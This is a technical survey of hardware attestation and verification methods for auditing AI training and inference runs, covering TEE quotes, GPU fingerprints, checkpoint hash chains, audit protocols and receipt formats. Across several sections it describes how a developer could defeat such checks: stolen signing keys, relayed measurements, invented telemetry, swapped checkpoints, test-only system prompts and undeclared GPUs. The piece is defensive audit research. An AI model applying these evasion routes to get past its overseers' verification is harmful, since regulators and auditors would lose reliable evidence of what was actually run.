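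The argument works for a developer that rents servers from a company with no interest in the audit's result. It fails if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer would then be certifying its own hardware. A cloud company that has invested in the developer falls between these two cases. For hardware on a company's own premises, *Proof of Cloud* suggests that a trusted outside authority could certify it, supported by tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion sensors. An AI audit of a large developer would probably need something like this, but nobody seems to have built it for AI servers.

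### What the proof and the prototype cover

*Proof of Cloud* includes a formal proof that its protocol is secure even if an attacker controls the host. The proof defines an ideal machine that can truthfully attest to being in the cloud, then shows that no observer can tell the real protocol from this machine. Any attack that works on the protocol would therefore also work on the ideal machine, which is impossible by definition. So if the verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM evidence come from the same physical platform.

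The theorem assumes honest chip vendors, correct certificates, unforgeable signatures, and no physical tampering. Under these assumptions, it shows that two pieces of evidence belong together, but an auditor must still rely on the operator's claim that the building is secure.

The theorem doesn't cover a developer that has already stolen an Intel key. Such a developer could try to pair a forged quote with genuine TPM evidence from a rented server by putting the hash of that server's TPM key in the forged quote. The five steps may not detect this, because they don't include a signed record of which processor belongs with which TPM. The data-centre operator could fix this by publishing the identifiers of its processors. A forged quote would then fail, because its Intel certificate would identify a processor that isn't on the list.

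The prototype ran on Google Cloud, with some tests on a local server. These are the approximate averages, from 500 runs each:

| Step | Managed cloud | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 s (virtual TPM) | 0.55 s (physical TPM) |
| TDX attestation | 0.05 s | 1.1 s (local server) |
| Comparing the registers | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

*Proof of Cloud* reports a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the managed cloud but not the stronger bare-metal version. Both delays are small compared with a 40-second window, and the TPM and TDX steps can run in parallel.

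Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Proof of Cloud* surveyed five cloud companies and found that only Google fully supported everything the bare-metal version needs. Microsoft offered managed TDX machines with virtual TPMs, and Amazon didn't offer TDX. AMD's chips lack the runtime registers that the design compares with the TPM's.

### Other ways to show where a computation ran

Intel has proposed a lighter scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. Flashbots describes the scheme from Intel's technical report and knows of no release date for it. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and each server generates its own resettable identifier when it first starts. The cloud company records the processors it buys and signs a statement that the server with a given identifier belongs to it. A manifest signed by Intel links the server's identifier to its processors. The quote contains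 the server's identifier, so the verifier can look for a matching statement.

Checking a server's identifier against the company's records catches attestations signed with a key stolen from a processor that was never in its fleet. The check doesn't measure the hypervisor, and it depends on good record-keeping. If the company sells a server without resetting or revoking its identifier, the buyer's machine will still appear to be in the data centre.

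Some cloud providers already offer partial evidence. For example, Google's certificates for virtual TPMs name the virtual machine and its project. But each provider has its own format, and these certificates don't cover bare-metal servers.

Network delay is another possible source, since no signal travels faster than light. If a server answers a message from a known place after a round trip of ρ seconds, it lies within

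r = ½ ρ κ c

of that place, where c is the speed of light and κ, about 2/3, allows for the lower speed in optical fibre. A host can add delay but can't remove any. A fast answer therefore shows that something is nearby, while a slow one doesn't show that it is far away.

### Identifying a GPU by its behaviour

All this evidence still depends on someone's signing keys. Some researchers study a GPU's behavior instead, on the theory that its timing is harder to fake than a key is to steal.

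*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of checking a GPU by timing a computation. An SGX enclave sends an unpredictable challenge to a program on an NVIDIA A100 in the same machine. The program uses the challenge to compute a checksum of its own code, and the enclave checks and times the answer. The program keeps the whole GPU busy, so any extra instruction should add measurable time. The unmodified program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. With one useless instruction added, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold.

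That result is impressive but fragile. The margin was a fifth of a millisecond, and it applies to a version without self-modifying code, a defence against some kinds of tampering. With it, the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, which leaves an attacker more unused capacity to exploit. The scheme also depends on a trustworthy GPU driver and enclave, and the test server's processor belongs to the Xeon generation from which researchers later extracted SGX keys.

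Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. A remote challenger sends puzzles and times the answers. There are four kinds:

- hash puzzles that need a lot of parallel work and memory
- chains of calculations that have to run one after another
- multiplications of large matrices, 32,768 numbers on a side, which use the same circuits as AI models
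- a memory test, in which the GPU has to keep a large block of random data in its own memory and hash it with a fresh nonce on request.

The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. When the GPU was also running a 72-billion-parameter language model, part of the block no longer fit in GPU memory, and the resulting delay was detectable. The challenger tests at random intervals of up to two minutes, so the operator can't move the block out between tests.

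These probes are better at detecting undeclared work than at confirming declared work. A 60 GB block takes up most of an H100's memory, so the developer can't train a large model on that GPU at the same time. The probes could therefore help determine whether the server was also doing other work, which a TDX quote doesn't show. But Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators, not proofs, and they set no formal thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

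Tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic can serve as a fingerprint. This fingerprint identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip, so a developer could reproduce one H100's fingerprint on any other H100.

### A certificate made from chip layout

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, wanted a result that others can check later. A GPU contains many processing blocks, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory, depending on the chip's layout. Their program measures these times and reduces them to a summary S. It then produces a certificate

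C = H(source) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(raw data) ‖ M

where M contains the decision rule and details of the device. The verifier checks the hashes and recalculates the conclusions from S, which doesn't require a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, each block's timing typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and the correlation between later maps and the first stayed above 0.9997. A simple classifier assigned all 358 blocks of an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 to the right chip. These are different products with different numbers of blocks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can tell two RTX 5090s apart. They rely on earlier research for that.

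The layout also reveals the type of GPU:

| GPU | Processing blocks | Groups found | Extra delay between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | None | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, so the even split is expected. If a provider billed for a B200 but supplied a V100, the map would show no groups, which would be hard to reconcile with the bill.

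The location test used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that responded, one gave an impossible result and was discarded. Measurements from the other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out 11 wrong sites. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which means the B200 was at most 79 km from it. An earlier test with fewer reference points couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a server said to be in Sofia.

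Alpay and Alpay's measurements don't seem to establish their claim that the fingerprint prevents relays. They argue that a stand-in server can't reproduce the GPU's map, but a server near the data centre could answer the network tests while a distant GPU supplied the map. The fast replies came from an open network port, not from the GPU, and one sweep of the B200's memory took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to cross the world several times.

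### What stops a prover from inventing the data

Most of the data in the topology certificate comes with no proof that a GPU produced it. The hashes show only that nobody has changed the data since the certificate was made. This matters less when a customer runs the program to check a provider, as Alpay and Alpay intended, than in an audit, where the developer would run it. Because the map is stable, someone who has measured a GPU once could forge believable readings for any later date.

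| | Topology certificate | Telemetry probes | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures the time | The program on the GPU | A remote challenger | An enclave on the same machine |
| What an auditor can check later without a GPU | The hashes and the conclusions | The answers to the puzzles, but not how long they took | At most a verdict signed by the enclave |
| What prevents invented data | Nothing, except for the network measurements | The challenger's own clock | The enclave, and so Intel's keys |

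The network measurements are the exception because RIPE Atlas made them and keeps a public record. An auditor can fetch them by measurement number and repeat the calculation without relying on the developer's copy.

A developer could make some of the telemetry puzzles non-interactive by deriving them from a beacon value and logging a hash of each answer. For the matrix puzzle, the auditor can check a stored product with a few random vectors, using roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Five rounds, the number Monfared and colleagues used, accept a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 32, and each extra round halves that bound. Storing one product takes about 4.3 GB. The beacon and the log show that somebody did the work within, say, 40 seconds, but not on which GPU. This approach doesn't work for the memory test, because its 350-millisecond gap would be too small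 to detect in a window more than a hundred times as long.

The developer could instead run the layout measurement inside the confidential virtual machine and put a hash of the summary in the TDX quote. Inventing the data would then require either a different program, which the quote's measurements would reveal, or a stolen Intel key. An auditor worried about stolen keys needs a live test that uses the auditor's own challenges and clock, and has to save a record of it at the time.

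## What environment proofs add to audits of AI training and inference

An auditor who is satisfied that the example server's chips were genuine and in the right building still doesn't know which model the server tested, on which questions, or what the model answered. To link these facts to the proof, the program in the confidential virtual machine has to hash the files it uses and put the hashes where the chip will sign them.

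### Binding an answer to the machine

*Attestable Audit* describes a simple arrangement in which the inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests) is open source and the weights are secret. The launch measurement and a log of opened files identify the program, and the auditor reads its source code. The program hashes the weights it has loaded and records the hash in the report data, a runtime register or the log. The auditor can trust the hash because they know how the program computes it.

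An answer needs a few more hashes. Let W be the weights, K the tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers a model works on), S the system prompt and other settings, q the question and r the response. After answering, the program computes

E = H("inference", H(W), H(K), H(S), H(q), H(r))

and adds E to the list that already ties the GPUs to the quote:

report data = H(n, H(G1), …, H(G8), E)

With SHA-384, the list grows from 416 to 464 bytes, and its SHA-512 hash still fills the 64-byte field. A year later, the auditor hashes the saved question and response and repeats the calculation. The developer can keep the weights secret and supply only H(W), and the auditor can still check that two evaluations used the same weights.

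*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines nearly the same set of hashes for a TDX machine with an H100. In a chat, it also hashes the earlier conversation, because the next answer depends on it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes a hash of the system prompt. Without that hash, a developer could tell the model to refuse every dangerous request during the test and remove the instruction afterwards.

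The program must hash the weights after loading them into protected memory. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again, the host could swap the file between the two reads. The scheme also relies on the encrypted GPU sessions described earlier. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified their protocol, but their model treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit and does not cover a host that reassigns the GPU.

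Binding doesn't stop a developer from running the test ten times and submitting the best score. To make repeated runs visible, the program can hash the whole question set, register a start record in the transparency log, and begin only after receiving the log's receipt. The auditor can then ask about any start record that has no matching result.

### A chain of training checkpoints

A training run lasts for weeks and produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Let C_i be the checkpoint at the end of day i, D_i the data used that day, and P the training settings. The program on the server computes

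E_i = H("training", H(C_(i−1)), H(D_i), H(P), H(C_i))

and requests a quote each day with a new beacon value. A checkpoint has to include the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm carries from step to step) as well as the weights. Otherwise the developer could alter that state overnight without changing any hash.

The auditor checks that each day starts from the checkpoint that ended the day before. In this invented example, two characters stand for each hash:

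| Stage | Starting checkpoint | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 3a | 91 | Checkpoint c7 |
| Day 2 | c7 | 0e | Checkpoint 58 |
| Day 3 | 58 | b4 | Checkpoint e2 |
| Day 4 | 6d | 27 | Checkpoint 19 |
| Evaluation | 19 | f5 (test set) | Score |

All five quotes have valid signatures, but day 4 starts from 6d, which no earlier proof lists as an output. The developer may have trained the model overnight on data it didn't want to declare, or restored a backup after a crash. If the developer can't provide a proof that lists 6d as its output, the auditor can't trace the evaluated model back past day 4.

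The auditor also needs to check the first checkpoint, since a developer could present a partly trained model as untrained. If the program generates the initial weights from a beacon value, the auditor can recompute them. An unbroken chain of checkpoints doesn't rule out a second chain, because the developer could copy checkpoint 58 to another server and train another model from it.

Hashing the data is harder than hashing the weights, because training programs usually leave large data sets on disk and read the records in random order. The host controls the disk and could change a record after the program has hashed the file. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it, and combine the results with a multiset hash, which gives the same value in any order:

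MSH = h(d_1) × h(d_2) × … × h(d_k) mod p

Here p is a large prime and d_1 to d_k are the records. In a toy version with p = 11 and record hashes of 3, 5 and 7, the product in any order is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. If the host supplies the first record twice and leaves out the third, the product is 45 and the remainder is 1. The real version uses a 2,048-bit prime and adds each record's index before hashing, so the host can't answer a request for record 5 with record 7. The value doesn't show the order in which the program chose the records, so the auditor has to rely on the program and its settings for that.

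The hash of a data set identifies it without describing its contents. To show a property of the contents, the developer can run a separate attested program that computes, for example, the distribution of text lengths and binds the result to the data's hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues also define a proof for preprocessing, because developers rarely train on a file exactly as it was published. A further proof links the ordinary hash of a data set to its multiset hash.

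These ideas extend *Laminator* (2024), an earlier system that runs on Intel SGX. It produces proofs of training, evaluation, inference, and the distribution of an attribute in the training data, and packages them with the vendor's certificates in an "assertion bundle" that a verifier can check. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a talk about both systems, Asokan reports that the proofs of training and evaluation added at most 0.35% to the running time. But the models were small classifiers, because SGX can't run large generative models efficiently.

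Neither system covers training on thousands of GPUs across many servers, which is how developers train their largest models. Each server processes part of the data and constantly exchanges results with the others, so one server's proof depends on what the others sent it. Multiplying the multiset hashes of the parts gives a hash of the whole data set. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the harder problems, such as a corrupted server in the middle of the run, to future work.

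### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* applies the same kind of binding to a complete safety evaluation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge designed it for two parties who distrust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't reveal its questions, because a developer who had them could train the model to pass. The protocol has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, another TEE makes a smaller version by storing its numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. It publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
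2. **Audit.** The TEE starts from a published image, creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer encrypts the model for this key, and the auditor encrypts its test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and outputs one overall result. It then signs an attestation that binds this result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a transparency log.
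3. **Use.** The TEE that serves customers fetches the earlier attestations from the log and stops if the loaded model has a different hash. Each customer can get an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The last step addresses the worry that a company could have one model evaluated and quietly serve a cheaper one. A customer can also keep the attestation and show it to a regulator as evidence of an answer that the audit should have caught.

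The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate part of a virtual machine. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per parameter. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, ToxicChat checks whether a model produces toxic answers, and the third was a summarisation task, scored by how similar the model's summaries were to reference texts. They then repeated the tests without an enclave and on an ordinary GPU, which ran the model at 16-bit precision:

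| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU (NVIDIA L40S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Summary score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure matches their table ($5.80 against $2.61), but the second seems to compare the ordinary CPU with the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). Using the table's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

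Most of that gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, but it cost twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs with confidential computing. That estimate looks cautious, at least for small models, because the protections reduced speed by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.7 in the H200 test described earlier, which also used an 8-billion-parameter model.

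The preparation step is less convincing than the audit. Its attestation shows that someone derived the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues present an audit of the small model as a valid approximation of an audit of the large one, but in their test, accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower in the enclave than on the GPU. A regulator interested in dangerous capabilities should want the test to run on the version the developer will deploy.

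In the prototype, the auditor also has to trust Amazon, which both runs the servers and signs the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' TEEs, so each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of leaking the weights or the questions, because one broken TEE is enough to expose them.

### Verifiable Compute

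EQTY Lab sells a commercial version of this idea, called Verifiable Compute. The company made the following claims in its December 2024 announcement. A "notary" rooted in hardware records every data object and piece of code used in training and inference. If a mandatory control isn't satisfied, a gate halts the AI system. If the system complies, the product issues a certificate that anyone can check in a browser, or audit "at any point in the future". The product runs on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors with TDX and on H100 and H200 GPUs, and the first customers were to receive it that month.

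If the claim about future audits is correct, the certificates are persistent in the sense used here. But the announcement doesn't explain whether a certificate contains the raw CPU quotes and GPU reports, how the product ties the GPUs to the CPU, or what happens when the vendor's certificates expire. The announcement includes no measurements or outside tests, and its supporting statements come from executives at Intel and NVIDIA, which sell the hardware. TEE.fail also affects the fifth-generation Xeon. An auditor who receives one of these certificates should ask for the chips' own signed reports and check them separately.

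### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes an open format for a receipt covering a single request and its response. The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard. Each receipt contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation, along with the time and the platform's measurements. A receipt is usually smaller than one kilobyte.

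The program creates a signing key inside the TEE and binds the public key to a TDX quote through the report data. It can then sign any number of receipts with that key, which is much more practical for a busy service than putting every answer in its own quote.

Like the first version, the July 2026 version of the draft doesn't carry CPU and GPU evidence together. It supports AWS Nitro and Intel TDX, with one attestation document per receipt. A server with an H100 can issue receipts, but they cover only the CPU, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. A separate draft by Kostal and colleagues covers the CPU and GPU together, but its format carries a verifier's result, not the chips' evidence.

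Tsyrulnikov's draft notes that a model hash doesn't show that the program loaded that model, and that hashes of a request and a response don't show that the request produced the response. Those conclusions depend on what the measured program does, as in the scheme above. The draft therefore requires a validator who claims TEE provenance to check the quote and the key as well as the receipt. On TDX, the validator must also require any register that identifies the program, because the two registers that usually do this are optional in the format.

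A developer who wants to use receipts for a later audit would have to make some adjustments:

- A receipt contains only the hash of the quote, so the developer has to save the quote itself.
- The time in the receipt comes from the program, so a transparency log should date it.
- The draft's usual freshness test compares the receipt with the current time, and a year-old receipt would probably fail.
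- The draft wants the nonce to come from the party checking freshness. A beacon value doesn't fit that rule, although it would serve the purpose.

### TRACE

TRACE is a format for the records of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. TRACE combines existing standards instead of replacing them, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

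A sample on the project page, *TRACE v0.1*, gives a good idea of the contents:

| | Attested Inference Receipt | TRACE sample record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and hash | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights |
| Activity | Hashes of one request and its response | Hash of the tool calls and their number |
| Rules in force | A version label | Hash of the policy and whether the system enforced it |
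| Hardware | Nitro or TDX measurements | One platform and one measurement |
| Verifier's result | None | Included |

Version 0.1 supports TDX, SEV-SNP and the H100, and version 0.2 is planned to support confidential GPUs in general. But the sample record lists only one platform, so it's unclear where the example server would put its nine reports.

The sample also describes an agent that uses an Anthropic model. A company that rents such a model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so the hash of them would have to come from Anthropic. An auditor should find out who computed the hash and whether the TEE covered that computation.

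Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that a TRACE record doesn't show that the model's decisions were correct, safe or legal. The format is also still a developer preview and may change before version 1.0, according to the project page. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE software in ten weeks, but automated systems download packages too, so the number doesn't show how many organisations use it. It was also briefly unclear where the project was based, because the foundation's announcement placed the technical work with the Coalition for Secure AI. The foundation and OPAQUE have since removed all mentions of the coalition, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026).

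### Machines that nobody declared

Environment proofs can't show that a developer has declared all its GPUs, because a chip can only sign statements about itself. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 GPUs and provides a valid proof for each. The proofs would look the same if it owned another 9,000 and trained its most dangerous model on those. No proof format can fix this, so the auditor needs an inventory that doesn't come from the developer.

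The chip maker's sales records are the most natural source, because the auditor can compare device identities. If NVIDIA's records show that the developer bought 1,200 GPUs and the proofs contain 1,000 different device certificates, the developer has to account for the other 200. They may be broken, in storage or sold. The auditor doesn't even need a proof from every machine. If the developer can't provide proofs for 200 of the 1,200 GPUs, and the auditor picks 20 from the list at random, the chance of missing all 200 is about

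(1,000/1,200)^20 ≈ 0.026

or less than 3%. This calculation is possible only because the list of 1,200 came from someone else.

Sales records leave out rented machines, second-hand purchases and smuggled chips. Electricity use gives a rough check on those. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 GPUs in a building, held in 125 servers of eight. If each server draws about 10 kW, together they draw about 1.25 MW. If the building draws 5 MW, it probably contains many more GPUs than the developer declared, although cooling and other equipment account for part of the difference. Power readings work only for buildings the auditor knows about, so cloud contracts, inspections and whistleblowers still matter.

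An audit also needs to account for GPU time. Over 30 days, 1,000 GPUs provide 720,000 GPU-hours. If the declared training runs and services account for only 500,000 of them, the developer could have used the other 220,000 for something else. A proof that covers the declared runs doesn't show whether the GPUs were idle during those hours.

### What it costs and who uses it

The developer pays twice, once for confidential mode and again for the hashing. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured only the second cost, by comparing runs on the same TDX machine with and without their system:

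| Task on one H100 | Without hashing | With hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Single-question test, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Session with 50 questions, same model | 227 s | 256 s |
| MMLU test, same model | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Fine-tuning, same model | 258 min | 262 min |
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min |
| Computing statistics for a data set | 332 min | 577 min |

In the last four rows, the program read the data from disk. Hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record, nearly constant across tests. It is therefore a small share of the total time when the model does a lot of work on each record, and most of the total when the model does little. Most of the time in the single-question test goes to hashing 15 GB of weights. *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result to avoid repeating this work.

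For a large training run, hashing the checkpoints should be practical. In the single-question test, the program hashed roughly half a gigabyte per second. At that speed, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about half an hour, and a developer could speed this up by hashing several parts at once.

Confidential mode itself adds the larger and less certain overhead, going by the H200 test. Asokan is more optimistic and counts the H100 among the developments that make AI work in a TEE efficient. Both assessments may be right, because the overhead depends heavily on how often data crosses between the CPU and the GPU. None of these measurements covers a model trained across several GPUs, where the overhead would also depend on whether the links between the GPUs are encrypted. A regulator who wants to require confidential mode for training should therefore ask for a trial on a full server first.

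There is little public evidence that frontier developers run their main work this way. Chantasantitam and colleagues say only that AI companies are exploring confidential virtual machines, and cite a research report on confidential inference that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in 2025. That report is evidence of interest rather than deployment, and it doesn't cover training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) still describes most widely available TEEs as CPU-based and full-scale training inside one as often impractical. Most developers probably couldn't give an auditor stored proofs of last year's training runs.

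### Other ways to check a training run

Researchers who work on verifying compliance with AI rules disagree about how much an audit should rely on the chips. Some see TEEs as the method most likely to be usable soon, because cloud companies already rent out the hardware, the developer can keep its weights secret, and the slowdown is tolerable. Most of the missing pieces are software and standards, which people can build without waiting for new chips.

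Other researchers are concerned with rival states. If one side designed the chips and the other side has them in its own building, each has a reason to distrust the signatures, so these researchers prefer to monitor a data centre from outside the AI chips. For example, a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, could record hashes of the data that servers exchange. Inspectors could later repeat randomly chosen parts of the work on a computer that both sides trust. Unlike a GPU, a tap can be simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine.

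Somebody has to install and guard the taps, and a tap outside a server can't capture what the eight GPUs inside exchange over NVLink. The trusted computer needs the real weights and data to repeat the work, so both sides have to agree on how to protect them there. A developer would also have to accept the taps before the run, whereas it can make a stored proof on its own.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines re-execution with a TEE. Its system, AFTUNE, runs training outside the TEE and records the intermediate results at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers. The developer commits to hashes of these results during training. A customer later chooses some blocks and steps, and a TEE recomputes them and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The main training run therefore avoids the overhead of confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* divides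 the work similarly for training that protects individuals' data. A TEE on the CPU holds the model and the random numbers, an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation, and the TEE recomputes a random sample of the GPU's results.

Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor recomputes k of them, the chance of missing all the false ones is

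(1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, that is about 5%. But a developer could train one model honestly up to some point, replace it with a completely different one, and continue honestly from there. Only one segment would be false, and an auditor who checked 300 of 10,000 segments at random would miss it 97% of the time. So the auditor should always recompute the segments in which the weights changed the most, in addition to a random sample.

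A third group is working on zero-knowledge proofs of training to avoid trusting any hardware. These would suit rival states well, but they still take far too long to generate. According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, a proof for one training iteration of VGG11, a small image classifier, takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 iterations would take almost three years. Asokan reports that proving a language model's inference takes about 13 minutes. These times will fall, but they would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before anyone could prove a frontier training run.

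Much of the disagreement is about who the auditor is. TEEs already offer national regulators more than the screenshots and PDFs they get today when checking a company on rented servers. A state checking a rival's data centre would find it hard to accept TEEs as the only evidence. None of the three methods finds undeclared machines by itself. A tap could show that more computation is happening in a known building than its owner declared, but a zero-knowledge proof gives no information about computations other than the one it covers.

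### Whether any rule asks for hardware evidence

The EU AI Act, which this research often cites, requires developers to provide technical documentation and, in some cases, logs and evaluations, but a chip doesn't have to sign them. Asokan quotes other requirements, such as that a data set should represent the people a system will affect, and developers can meet these with ordinary documents too. Hardware evidence could make such documents more credible.

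Standards bodies are beginning to connect attestation with compliance audits. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, now in public review as version 0.9.6, describes how a machine could keep proving its state while it runs, not only at launch. An annex shows how this evidence might support existing compliance frameworks, including one from NIST. The annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements, so an auditor can use it as a basis for accepting attestation as evidence but not for demanding it.

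A regulator that wants such evidence would therefore have to require it in its own rules or in an agreement with the developer. It would need to do this before the run, while the developer can still save the evidence.
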